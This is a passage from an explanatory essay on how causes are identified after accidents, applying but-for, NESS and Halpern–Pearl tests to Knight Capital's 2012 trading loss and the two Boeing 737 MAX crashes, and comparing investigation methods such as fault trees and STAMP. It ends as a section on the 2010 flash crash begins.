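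Some of these answers are much more certain than others. An engineer with a copy of the router could install the code on all eight servers, send in the same 212 orders and watch what happened. (This is harder with AI agents, which may behave differently each time someone replays an event.) No such experiment can show whether a second technician would have noticed the missing code, or whether a reader of the emails would have understood them within an hour and a half. The SEC wrote only that a double-check or a procedure for handling the emails "could have" prevented the event, while the but-for test requires showing that it would have. For factors like these, the best available answer is a probability that the harm would not have happened without the factor, which statisticians call the probability of necessity.

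The answers also depend on which outcome one wants to explain. The missed server helped trigger the router's malfunction. The lack of an automatic limit did not cause the router to malfunction, but it turned the malfunction into a $460 million loss. The attempted repair made the loss grow faster, though it is hard to say how much faster because the SEC did not estimate how much of the loss came after the repair.

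Using a new flag would have saved Knight about $460 million, and so would updating the eighth server, but doing both would have saved no more. Each failure was necessary for the whole loss, so the table does not show what share of the loss each one caused. Dividing the loss among them requires a further method, such as degrees of responsibility or Shapley values.

### When there is a spare cause

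The but-for test works well for Knight because none of the main factors would have caused the loss without the others. If the technician had instead missed two servers, and the orders from either one would have been enough to bankrupt the firm, neither server's orders would pass the test. The firm would have gone bankrupt without them because of the other server's orders. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it is also why neither of two fires that reach a house together passes the test.

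A related problem, pre-emption, arises when one cause takes effect before another that would have produced the same result. Suppose an exchange halts trading in a share if its price falls too far too fast, and two trading programs, A and B, each hold enough shares in a small company to trigger a halt by selling them all. Both send their sell orders, but A's arrive a few milliseconds earlier. The price collapses, and the exchange halts trading before B's orders execute. A clearly caused the halt, but it fails the but-for test because B's orders would have triggered a halt anyway if A had not sold. B fails the test too, so the halt appears to have no cause.

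The legal scholars Hart and Honoré suggested a way around the first problem, and Richard Wright later developed their idea into the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. Under this test, as *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) explains it, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that actually existed and together were enough to produce the result.

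If both programs' orders arrive at the same instant and all of them execute, an investigator first lists the conditions that existed: A sold, B sold, there were few buyers, and the exchange had a rule for halting trading. The investigator then looks for a set of these conditions that was enough to produce a halt. A's sales, the lack of buyers and the halting rule were enough by themselves. Without A's sales, the other two conditions in that set would not have stopped trading, so A's sales were necessary to the set and A is a cause. B is also a cause, because the same reasoning applies to a set that contains B's sales instead of A's. The test identifies A as a cause because it lets the investigator leave B's sales out of the first set even though B did sell. The but-for test removes only A's sales, and B's sales would still have halted trading, so it misses A's effect.

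John Stuart Mill thought the cause, strictly speaking, was the whole set of conditions that were together sufficient for the effect. The philosopher J. L. Mackie counted each condition in the set as a cause, and the NESS test is closer to his view. At Knight there was really only one such set, which included the old code, the disabled stop function, the reused flag and the missed server, so the NESS test gives the same answers as the but-for test.

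Pre-emption is more difficult. When A's orders arrive first, B's decision to sell, the lack of buyers and the halting rule still seem sufficient to produce a halt. If they are, B counts as a cause even though none of its orders executed. A stricter definition of "sufficient" avoids this result. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) defines sufficiency through causal laws and begins with direct causes, so an investigator can follow the process one step at a time. B's orders could stop trading only by executing, and none did, so the chain from B to the halt breaks at that step. The chain from A is complete because A's orders executed and drove the price down.

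Neither version of the test counts a factor as a cause if it only adds to something already sufficient. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) discusses a poisoning in which any set of conditions sufficient to kill Bob has to include Julie's poison, so Jane's is never a necessary element. The NESS test therefore does not count Jane as a cause of his death, and the paper objects because she plainly contributed. B would be left out in the same way if A's sales were enough to halt trading and B sold a tenth as much at the same moment. An investigator could reply that B did not cause the halt but did cause the price to fall a little further. That seems right for prices, which can fall by different amounts. It is less satisfying for a death, and the paper suggests thinking of causes as contributions instead.

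### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl tried to remove the ambiguity in words such as "sufficient" by expressing the question of causation in a mathematical model. Halpern argues in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that this makes disagreements easier to locate, because people who agree on a model can work out what caused what and can then disagree only about whether the model describes the world correctly.

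A model of this kind has variables and equations. In the example where A's orders arrive first, five variables are enough, each equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

- A: program A sends its sell orders.
- B: program B sends its sell orders.
- AX: A's orders execute. This equals A.
- BX: B's orders execute. This is 1 if B is 1 and AX is 0, because B's orders fail once A's have caused a halt.
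- H: the exchange halts trading. This is 1 if AX or BX is 1.

The equations work in one direction. Setting AX to 1 makes H equal 1, but an outside decision to halt trading would not make A's orders execute. We can therefore replace a variable's equation with a fixed value and work forward through the others to find what would have happened if that variable had been different.

There have been three versions of the definition. In the most recent, from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, a factor is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

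1. The factor and the outcome both actually happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if those variables keep their actual values and the factor changes, the outcome does not happen.
3. The factor contains nothing unnecessary, so no smaller part of it would meet the first two conditions.

The second condition for X = x to be a cause of an outcome is that setting X to some other value x′, while holding some set of variables W at their actual values w, would prevent the outcome. If W is empty, this is the ordinary but-for test. The third condition is that a cause has no unnecessary parts. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

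The table shows the model running under different assumptions.

| Situation | A | B | AX | BX | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A does not sell | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A does not sell, and BX stays at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B does not sell | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row is the but-for test, which A fails because B's orders cause the halt if A does not sell. The third row holds BX at its actual value, so B's orders do not execute. Without A there is then no halt, so A is a cause. B is not a cause, because A's orders still execute and cause the halt when B does not sell, whichever other variables are held at their actual values.

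Suppose instead that the orders arrive together and all execute, so that BX equals B. Changing A alone doesn't prevent the halt, because B's orders still execute, and holding BX at its actual value of 1 only guarantees the halt. Changing both A and B prevents it. Halpern says that in such a case the pair is the cause and each member is "part of a cause". An investigator writing for the public could reasonably call both programs causes, since that is what most people would mean by the word.

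The two earlier versions of the definition also allowed giving other variables values they never had, for example by supposing that B did not sell. This made each program a full cause, but it gave strange results in other cases. If a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, the two votes for the loser did not cause the victory. Under the earlier versions, adding a third candidate who got no votes made those two votes causes, because one could imagine some of the winner's supporters switching to that candidate. Restricting the test to values the variables actually had removes this problem.

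The result depends on which variables the model includes. If it contained only A, B and H, with a halt whenever either program sells, it would treat the two programs alike and could not show that A acted first. As *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) points out, the model needs a variable whose value depends on which of the two possible causes actually operated. In practice, this requires a record of which orders executed, and the definition can't replace that record if the exchange has lost it.

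Whoever draws up the model has some power over the result, because only things that appear in it as changeable variables can be causes. If Knight had built a model that included the technician's work as a variable but treated the company's lack of an automatic limit as a fixed background fact, that lack could not have been identified as a cause. Halpern considers this freedom to choose the model an advantage, because courts already argue about which description of events is right. That is fair, as long as the other side can see the model and propose additions.

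### Omissions and what is normal

Most of the causes at Knight were omissions. Nobody deleted the old code, retested it, copied the new code to the eighth server, checked the installation or read the emails. The but-for test and the Halpern–Pearl definition both allow omissions to be causes.

Too many omissions count as causes if the only test is whether acting would have prevented the harm. Halpern gives the example of a hospital patient who stays ill because his doctor forgot to treat him. If the hospital has 100 doctors, any of the other 99 could also have treated him, and he would have recovered, so their omissions pass the same test as his own doctor's. At Knight, anyone in the building with access to the servers could have disconnected the router at 9:31, but it would make no sense to list each of them as a cause.

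One solution is to leave the other doctors out of the model, but then the modeler has in effect decided the answer in advance. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock instead added a ranking of situations by how normal they are. An alternative can show that something was a cause only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. A world in which the man's own doctor treats him is more normal than the real one, because doctors normally treat the patients assigned to them. They do not normally treat other doctors' patients, so the other 99 do not count as causes.

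This also helps explain why people don't say that Knight's customers caused the loss by sending orders, although it would not have happened without those orders. The missed server still counts as a cause because a day on which the technician updated all eight servers would have been less strange than the real one, while a day without customer orders would have been stranger. Lawyers similarly treat the lightning that starts a forest fire as a cause and the oxygen as a condition.

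Normality also distinguishes cases with the same structure. In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has already decided not to poison it. The person would have died only if there had been poison and no antidote, just as trading would have continued only if neither program had sold. The equations are identical, yet most people would say that the programs caused the halt and that the antidote did not save the person. A definition based only on the equations must give the same answer in both cases, but Halpern and Hitchcock can distinguish them because poison in coffee is not normal.

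"Normal" can mean what usually happens, what people have agreed to do, or what the law requires, and these standards can conflict. Old code often stays on servers for years in large firms, so Knight's failure to delete Power Peg may have been normal by the first standard. The lack of written procedures for installing router code is easier to criticize because it departed from the firm's own practice. The SEC found that other groups at Knight had written procedures. One trading group even had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies when they passed set limits on profit and loss.

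The emails are a less obvious case. Knight's staff generally did not read such messages as they came in, and had not been told to treat them as alerts, so not acting on them was normal there. Knight had no procedure for monitoring error messages, and the SEC criticized the firm for that rather than naming the people who had received the emails.

A standard this flexible can be abused. Halpern acknowledges that a modeler could deny that almost anything was a cause by choosing a ranking that makes the necessary alternatives abnormal. He answers that psychologists have studied how people make these judgments, and that the law supplies standards. For example, people can treat a seat belt that breaks in a crash as a cause if it was weaker than the law requires. If the belt met the legal standard and broke under extreme force, they would blame the circumstances of the crash.

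Normality can also interfere with the treatment of pre-emption. Halpern describes an engineer who switches a train from the left track to the right, although the tracks rejoin further on and the train would have arrived either way. In one model of the story, holding fixed the fact that the train did not take the left track makes moving the switch a cause of the arrival, because otherwise the train would have had nowhere to go. Halpern rejects this result because a train that fails to take the track its switch is set for is less normal than what really happened. But the third row of the trading table is also odd, since B's orders reach an open market and fail to execute. The cases probably differ, because orders fail for many ordinary reasons and trains rarely fail to follow the switch, but the formal definition still relies on someone's judgment about which alternatives are reasonable.

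### What the SEC charged

The SEC charged Knight under the market access rule, not for having faulty code. The rule requires brokers with direct access to the markets to maintain controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks. The SEC said this was the first case brought under the rule. The law firm WilmerHale considered the case informative because the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* highlights the charges that Knight had no control comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it, and that it relied on people rather than automated alerts to monitor its financial exposure.

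Knight would have been breaking the rule even if the technician had updated every server and nothing had gone wrong on August 1. The SEC said the violation began no later than July 14, 2011, more than a year before the bad trades. It therefore did not have to show that any particular control would have prevented the loss, or rely on the more uncertain counterfactuals in the table.

As a result, the violations the SEC found only partly overlap with the causes of the loss. Some violations, such as the lack of automatic limits, contributed to it. Another was that the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls and procedures did comply. Correct wording would not have stopped the router. The SEC also found that Knight had wrongly marked many of the runaway sales and had not arranged to borrow the shares it was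 selling short, but these violations were consequences of the malfunction. Reusing the flag was necessary for the loss, yet the SEC did not charge it as a separate violation.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had already lost. The SEC also censured the firm and criticized its response to an earlier accident. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the real market, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's operating hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added a test-data check to a checklist. It did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. Under the settlement, Knight had to hire an independent consultant to examine how the firm developed and installed software, controlled its order routers, limited its financial exposure and responded to incidents.

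## How accident investigators list causes: the two 737 MAX crashes

The SEC could penalize Knight without proving what had caused its losses. Air accident investigators, by contrast, must explain what happened and may not penalize anyone.

### Causes without blame

Under Annex 13, investigators report an accident's causes, its contributing factors, or both. Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) investigated the first 737 MAX crash. Its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) includes a warning at the front that KNKT's reports "may be misleading if used for any other purpose" than safety. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB) investigated the second crash. The foreword to its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) quotes Annex 13's ban on apportioning blame.

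Unlike the Australian bureau, KNKT sets no minimum probability for a contributing factor, so a factor could qualify even if removing it would have made the crash only slightly less likely.

US law requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to establish the "cause or probable cause" of an accident. "Probable" describes how sure the board is, not how large a part the cause played. The board can include several causes in its statement of probable cause and list contributing factors beside it, but readers tend to take the statement as the real answer. Indonesia's KNKT named no single probable cause for the Lion Air crash and listed nine contributing factors. The Ethiopian bureau named one probable cause for the Ethiopian Airlines crash, and investigators from two other countries objected to what it left out.

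### How MCAS worked

Pilots control the pitch of a 737 in two ways. They can pull or push the control column to move the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. They can also tilt the stabilizer, the whole horizontal part of the tail, so that the aircraft holds its pitch without constant pressure on the column. This is called trimming, and pilots normally do it with an electric switch.

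The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing's tests showed the engines would affect its handling at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing added MCAS to push the nose down in those conditions by moving the stabilizer. According to KNKT, this helped the MAX pass a certification rule on how the controls feel near a stall, and kept the aircraft similar enough to older 737s that their pilots would not need simulator training.

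The MAX has two flight control computers and an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose. Only one computer runs MCAS on any flight, and at the time of the crashes it read only the sensor on its own side. When the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and that sensor showed a high angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees a second, reaching its limit of 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. If a pilot used the electric trim switch, MCAS stopped and reset. It could start again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle.

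Pulling back on the column normally interrupts nose-down electric trim on a 737, but Boeing had to disable that feature while MCAS was operating. Boeing first limited each MCAS activation to 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests. The stabilizer could move only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two full activations could push it to its physical limit if the pilots did not correct the first.

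Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would notice the movement, respond within three seconds, use trim to relieve the force on the column and, if necessary, follow a memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Its simulator tests of this failure moved the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees and did not reproduce a false sensor reading with all the alarms it would set off. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to correct each one with trim.

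### The flight that landed

On October 28, 2018, after several days of faulty speed and altitude readings, an engineer in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a nearly new Lion Air MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high. That evening the aircraft left for Jakarta as Lion Air 043.

As it lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall. He compared the instruments, decided his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot, traveling in the cockpit, warned that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back. The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric trim. When he switched it back on, the nose-down movement returned almost at once, so he switched it off again and the crew trimmed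 by hand with a wheel all the way to Jakarta.

MCAS activated 12 times before the crew found the solution, which took them 3 minutes and 40 seconds. People who blame the pilots of the next flight can correctly point out that this crew survived the same fault in the same aircraft, though Boeing's critics are also right that the crew needed more than three minutes to handle something Boeing expected pilots to handle in seconds. The comparison between the two flights is imperfect because this crew had a third pilot to help, and the captain had talked to the engineer about the sensor before departure.

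In the aircraft's log, the captain recorded the speed and altitude warnings and a warning light about control pressure. He left out the use of the cutout switches and the shaking column, which he thought was a result of the other faults. In a separate safety report, he wrote that the trim had run "to the wrong direction". The airline's safety department acknowledged that report at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft crashed.

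### Lion Air 610

The same aircraft left Jakarta at about 6:20 a.m. on October 29 with 189 people on board. The captain's column started shaking as the nose lifted. The first officer reported a flight control problem to the controller, who kept giving the crew new headings.

A timeline from the Indonesian report, reproduced by the pilot Albright, shows how MCAS depended on the flaps. When the flaps first retracted, the stabilizer moved nose-down for about ten seconds. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again, and MCAS could not activate while they were out. Two and a half minutes later the flaps began to retract once more, and the voice recorder picked up no discussion of it. MCAS then activated 16 times in less than four minutes, and each time the crew trimmed the nose back up.

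Meanwhile, the first officer was looking for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which he found almost four minutes after the captain first asked for its memorized steps. Near the end of the flight, the captain gave him control without mentioning that he had been countering the aircraft's nose-down trim. One activation moved the trim from 5.4 units to 3.4, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. Further activations lowered it again. The force on his column reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75, and he could not stop the descent into the Java Sea.

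### Nine factors and one claim about them

KNKT's nine contributing factors fit into five groups. The last column of the table applies the but-for test to each factor, using evidence from elsewhere in the Indonesian report.

| Group | Contributing factor | Would the crash have happened without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Design | MCAS relied on one sensor | Almost certainly not, if it had compared both |
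| Design | The alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on this aircraft | Perhaps not, if it had led engineers to the fault |
| Certification | Boeing's assumptions about pilots' responses followed industry guidance but were wrong | Probably not, if better ones had led to a safer design |
| Certification | An incomplete review of the effects in the cockpit made a single sensor seem acceptable | Probably not, for the same reason |
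| Certification | Manuals and training did not cover MCAS | Unclear |
| Maintenance | A repair shop miscalibrated the replacement sensor | Almost certainly not |
| Maintenance | The installation test did not reveal the error, and KNKT could not establish that the engineer did it properly | Probably not, if a proper test had taken place |
| Airline | The previous crew's log left out the shaking column and the runaway stabilizer procedure | Perhaps not |
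| Crew | The pilots did not manage the alarms, MCAS and radio calls effectively | Probably not |

Sources differ on what the chief investigator, Nurcahyo Utomo, told reporters about how the nine factors combined. FOX 13 Seattle's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) quotes him as saying, "If one of the nine hadn't occurred, maybe the accident wouldn't have happened". *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) gives a firmer version from the New York Times, in which all nine had to happen together and the crash would not have happened if any one of them had been absent.

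The firmer version goes beyond the evidence, although it holds for relying on a single sensor. The right-hand sensor was working, and comparing the two would have exposed a difference of 21 degrees. The case is weaker for the missing alert. For the alert to have prevented the crash, the previous crew would have had to log it, the engineer in Jakarta to look up the right procedure, and the check to reveal the error. If each step had an 80% chance of success, all three would have succeeded only about half the time.

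The claim is even weaker for training. Boeing had told airlines about MCAS before the Ethiopian crash, but this did not prevent it. KNKT's view that pilots who knew about MCAS would have had a better chance is still reasonable.

The installation test is a different case because nobody knows whether it was done properly. The engineer in Bali said the result was satisfactory, but the photographs he offered as proof came from another aircraft. US investigators and Boeing later fitted a sensor deliberately misaligned by 33 degrees, and it failed the same kind of test. KNKT concluded that a proper test would also have caught the 21-degree error. This makes it likely that the test was done incorrectly or skipped, but doesn't establish which.

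The softer version is true of all nine factors, but it is also true of many things that KNKT did not list. For example, the left computer runs MCAS on the first flight after the aircraft is powered up, and the left and right computers then alternate between flights. Lion Air 610 was the first flight of the day. On the second flight, MCAS would have used the good sensor and stayed inactive, although the captain's column would still have shaken. The timetable was therefore a but-for cause of the crash, but investigators would have no good reason to recommend changing it.

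### Ethiopian 302

Ethiopian Airlines 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on March 10, 2019. Seconds after takeoff, its left angle-of-attack sensor began reading far too high, and the captain's control column started shaking. The plane crashed about six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board.

The flight data recorder had no entry for MCAS. EAIB therefore inferred that MCAS had activated when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up, and a computer had commanded a nose-down movement at MCAS's particular speed. When a computer command produced no movement, investigators inferred that the crew had used the cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim.

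France's accident investigation bureau, BEA, which downloaded the recorders for the Ethiopians, gives the fullest account of the crew's actions. The captain tried to engage the autopilot, although the stall procedure called for disconnecting it. It engaged on the third attempt and stayed on for 33 seconds. The automatic throttle remained at takeoff thrust. When the flaps retracted, the first MCAS activation moved the trim from 4.6 units to 2.1. The captain pulled on the control column with 100 to 125 pounds of force but trimmed nose-up for only two seconds. During the second activation he trimmed nose-up for nine seconds, which reversed that activation but not the first.

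The first officer then suggested the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. According to the times in EAIB's transcript, this was about 40 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, much sooner than the crew of Lion Air 043 reached the same remedy. But when they used the switches, the stabilizer was still far nose-down and the aircraft was flying at 332 knots, close to its limit of 340. When they tried to trim by hand, the first officer reported that it wasn't working. The aircraft passed its speed limit, and nobody reduced thrust. In the last half-minute, another MCAS command moved the stabilizer, which could have happened only if the crew had turned the electric trim back on.

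### The dispute over the Ethiopian findings

Ethiopia's investigators gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS due to a false sensor reading, and its "unrecoverable" activation, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The French agency BEA noted that the contributing factors also concerned only MCAS. The French and American investigators accepted that MCAS was a cause, but disagreed with Ethiopia about why the sensor had failed and whether the crew's actions belonged on the list.

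Ethiopian investigators thought "production quality defects" had probably damaged the sensor, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. BEA and the NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had hit the sensor and torn off its vane. BEA relied on wind-tunnel tests, modeling and failure analysis by the sensor's manufacturer, which found no other scenario that fitted the data. Both agencies accepted the analysis, although the manufacturer had an interest in ruling out a production defect. The NTSB complained that Ethiopia had received this evidence and left it out of the final report.

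The cockpit transcript is consistent with either a bird strike or an electrical defect. Six seconds after the column began to shake, the first officer called out an anti-icing caution, and he later read out "left alpha vane", the name of the sensor. A bird strike that broke the wires that heat the vane would be expected to produce this caution, but an electrical defect could have produced it too.

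Unlike a bird strike, a defective batch of sensors would be a reason to inspect other aircraft and would add a manufacturer to the list of those at fault. In either case, the design let MCAS repeatedly push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and bird strikes are common enough that designers have to expect them. The dispute over why the sensor failed therefore had little effect on MCAS's place among the causes.

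The argument over the crew mattered more. BEA wanted five contributing factors added:

- the crew did not follow the procedures for a stall warning and unreliable airspeed before MCAS first activated
- the captain insisted on engaging the autopilot
- the crew used too little electric trim
- the captain did not reduce thrust, which made the forces on the column and the trim wheel unmanageable
- the airline distributed information about MCAS only through an electronic system called Logipad, without checking that pilots had understood it

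The NTSB similarly argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures that existed at the time. Whether the situation was "unrecoverable" depends on which point in the flight is meant. More electric trim during the first activation would probably have saved the flight. The crew had far fewer options once the stabilizer was nose-down, the speed was above the limit and the trim wheel was stuck. A statement that fits the last minute of the flight is therefore misleading if applied to the second minute.

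Logipad also helps to resolve a disagreement about training. Ethiopian investigators criticized the lack of documentation on MCAS for pilots. The NTSB called this misleading because Boeing had sent the information to every MAX operator four months before the crash. Boeing could have informed the airline without the information reaching these two pilots in a usable form.

Each country had interests to protect. Ethiopia's government owns the airline, and the United States is home to Boeing and to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approved the MAX. France is home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival, so it has less reason to excuse Boeing, which makes BEA's findings about the crew more credible. BEA also said that the published transcript omitted passages showing the difficulties of the first officer, who had about 300 hours of flying experience.

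The head of the Ethiopian inquiry, Amdeye Ayalew, publicly blamed Boeing for failing to disclose the problems with MCAS early, according to Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737-8 Max* (2022). Annex 13 lets participating states have their comments appended to a final report, and BEA did so. The NTSB (2022) published its comments on its own website because the Ethiopians had not included them. Under the definition of a contributing factor, listing the crew's mistakes does not reduce MCAS's role in the crash. The agencies still had reason to dispute the list, because the public was likely to read it as a division of blame.

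### The crash as a fault tree

Investigators have several methods for moving from a sequence of events to a list of causes, and the choice of method affects what they find. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backward. At each step the engineer asks what would bring the event about directly, and notes whether all of the answers are necessary or any one is enough. A simple tree for Lion Air 610 looks like this:

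- The pilots lose control, if both of these happen:
  - MCAS keeps pushing the nose down, which requires all of the following:
    - the sensor it uses reads too high, through miscalibration or damage
    - the flaps are up
    - the autopilot is off
  - The crew does not cancel the effect, which requires both of the following:
    - they trim too little
    - they leave the electric trim connected

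Engineers then look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events at the bottom of the tree that are enough to cause the event at the top. Each event in such a set is necessary for the set to be sufficient, as the NESS test also requires. Every set in this tree includes exactly one bad sensor. Boeing did not make a fault tree for an unwanted MCAS activation, because the rules required one only for failures classed as hazardous or catastrophic. KNKT thought this analysis and a related one would have exposed the weakness.

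A fault tree can also include probabilities. Suppose the sensor feeding MCAS fails once in 10 million flight hours. If crews lose control in one of every 100 such failures, the fault destroys one aircraft per billion hours, roughly the limit regulators set for catastrophic failures. Crews lost control on two of the three flights described above. At that rate, the fault would destroy one aircraft every 15 million hours. Three flights are too few to establish a rate, but if the true figure were one in 100, the chance of two or more losses in three flights would be about 1 in 3,400.

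KNKT's calculation shows how much depended on the "major" label. A major failure could happen up to once in 100,000 hours, while a hazardous one had to be rarer than once in 10 million. KNKT counted one failure in the roughly one million hours that the MAX fleet's sensors had accumulated. That rate is acceptable for a major failure but ten times too high for a hazardous one. A single failure is weak evidence of a rate, however, and Boeing's longer record for the 737 shows 25 stall-warning events, mostly from sensor failures, in more than 240 million hours, or about one in 10 million. By that figure the sensor was close to the stricter limit, so the possible consequences of a single bad reading are a stronger objection to the design than the failure rate.

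The multiplication is valid only if the second probability describes crews who already have a bad sensor. The false reading that triggered MCAS also shook the control column and set off speed and altitude warnings, which made it harder for the pilots to diagnose the problem. Multiplying the sensor's failure rate by the pilots' error rate in a cockpit without those distractions would therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

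### The crash as a series of failed defenses

The psychologist James Reason compared an organization's defenses to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. He distinguished active failures, which are mistakes made by people close to the accident, from latent conditions, which may go unnoticed for years.

For Lion Air 610, the first defense was Boeing's hazard assessment, which used the wrong assumptions about pilots. The second was the FAA's review, but some of the FAA's specialists may not have known that Boeing had raised the limit on how far the MCAS software could move the stabilizer from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, because Boeing had not updated one of the main safety documents. The third was Xtra Aerospace, which repaired the sensor using a test instrument with a switch that could hide a calibration error, and had no written instructions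 for the instrument. The remaining defenses were the installation test on Bali, the captain's log entry, the engineer in Jakarta, the airline's safety department and the pilots.

This method includes people and organizations that hardly appear in the fault tree. It can also make a defense look more effective than it was. The engineer in Jakarta followed a procedure for the altitude warning but left out a leak test. His omission made no difference to the crash, although it was a breach and looks like a hole in the defense. KNKT found that neither of the procedures for the faults in the log would have detected the biased sensor, even if he had completed them.

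Reason's picture also suggests that defenses fail separately, but at Boeing one mistaken assumption weakened several of them. Boeing expected pilots to recognize and correct the movement easily, so it accepted a single sensor and did without extra training. MCAS fits the picture awkwardly, because Boeing installed it to make the aircraft handle safely and it became the source of the danger on both flights.

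### The crash as a failure of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) for accidents in which the parts may all work as specified. STAMP treats safety as a control problem. People, software and organizations each control something, based on a model of its condition that they update through feedback. An accident happens when this control fails to keep the system within safe limits.

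CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is her procedure for applying this to an accident. An investigator identifies the safety limit the system crossed, maps who controls what, and asks why each controller's actions seemed reasonable at the time. The investigator then looks for flaws in the system as a whole and recommends changes.

In this case, the safety limit might be that automatic trim must never push the nose down hard when the aircraft is not close to a stall. MCAS controlled the stabilizer and relied on one sensor for the angle of attack, which gave it a false reading. The software did what Boeing had specified. The pilots also lacked accurate information, because nobody had told the Lion Air crew that MCAS existed, and the alert that would have shown the sensors disagreeing did not work. Pulling back on the column, their usual way of interrupting nose-down trim, had no effect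 on MCAS.

The same questions apply to Boeing and the FAA. Boeing controlled the design and relied on an assumption about pilots that it had not tested with the full set of alarms. The FAA had delegated part of the certification work to Boeing, so its understanding of MCAS depended partly on documents Boeing supplied. An investigator using CAST would treat the missing update to the safety document as lost feedback and ask how the FAA should learn of such a change in future.

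A fault tree suggests using a second sensor, and Boeing did redesign MCAS to use both. CAST is more likely to produce recommendations about what pilots, engineers and regulators need to know, and when. However, CAST gives no probabilities, and it defines every accident as a failure of control, so an investigator can always find inadequate control somewhere. Investigators need another test, such as the but-for test, to separate flaws that affected the outcome from those that only look bad in hindsight.

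### Long lists and stopping points

One objection to this kind of investigation is that a long list of factors makes the manufacturer's part look smaller. Five of KNKT's nine factors concern design and certification, but this doesn't mean that Boeing and the FAA account for five-ninths of the crash, because the number depends on how KNKT divided the list. It could have combined the five into one factor called "unsafe design", or split the crew's difficulties into trimming, checklists, communication and the change of control. According to Molloy, KNKT stressed that it had not listed the factors to show their degree of contribution.

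People still read the list that way despite the warning. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reduces the nine factors to two words in its headline and presents them as blame, which KNKT disclaims. The Indonesian aviation expert Gerry Soejatman put most of the blame on Boeing. Albright also criticized Boeing, but thought the pilots could have survived by using the cutout switches or leaving the flaps extended. He held Lion Air responsible for letting them fly with so little experience.

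Investigators reply that the list is meant to prevent the next accident, and that shortening it to satisfy a sense of justice would leave some hazards in place. Graham Braithwaite, a professor of accident investigation quoted by Molloy, said the MAX had raised issues for the whole industry and was "not just a Boeing problem". KNKT addressed recommendations to seven organizations, including the repair shop and Indonesia's air traffic service. The investigators' defense is a good one, but the list doesn't tell the public whose failure was worst, which is a reasonable question. Courts later have to answer a version of that question under different rules.

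The search for a "root cause" has a related weakness. The answer depends on which branch the investigator follows and where the inquiry stops, and the physical evidence does not determine either choice. Along one branch, the aircraft crashed because a sensor gave wrong readings, and the readings were wrong because the sensor was poorly calibrated, probably because Xtra Aerospace had no written instructions for its test instrument. Along another, wrong readings could cause a crash because MCAS relied on only one sensor. Boeing accepted that design because it classed the failure as major, and it based that classification on industry assumptions about pilots. A US House committee went back further in 2020 and criticized the commercial pressure on Boeing to compete with Airbus.

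Investigators tend to trace causes back only as far as the ones somebody could still change. That suits their purpose, but it makes the list depend on the powers of whoever will receive the recommendations. For example, KNKT asked the FAA to review its assumptions about pilots, but it had no one to ask for less competition between aircraft manufacturers.

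## When many automated systems interact: the 2010 flash crash

As far as anyone can tell, the main programs trading during the flash crash of May 6, 2010 behaved much as their owners had designed them to, and prices collapsed because of how the programs reacted to one another. Nobody has found one that, like Knight's router or Boeing's MCAS, did something its operators did not want. Regulators, economists and the exchange's owner have studied the same half hour and disagree about which reactions mattered most.

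### The official account

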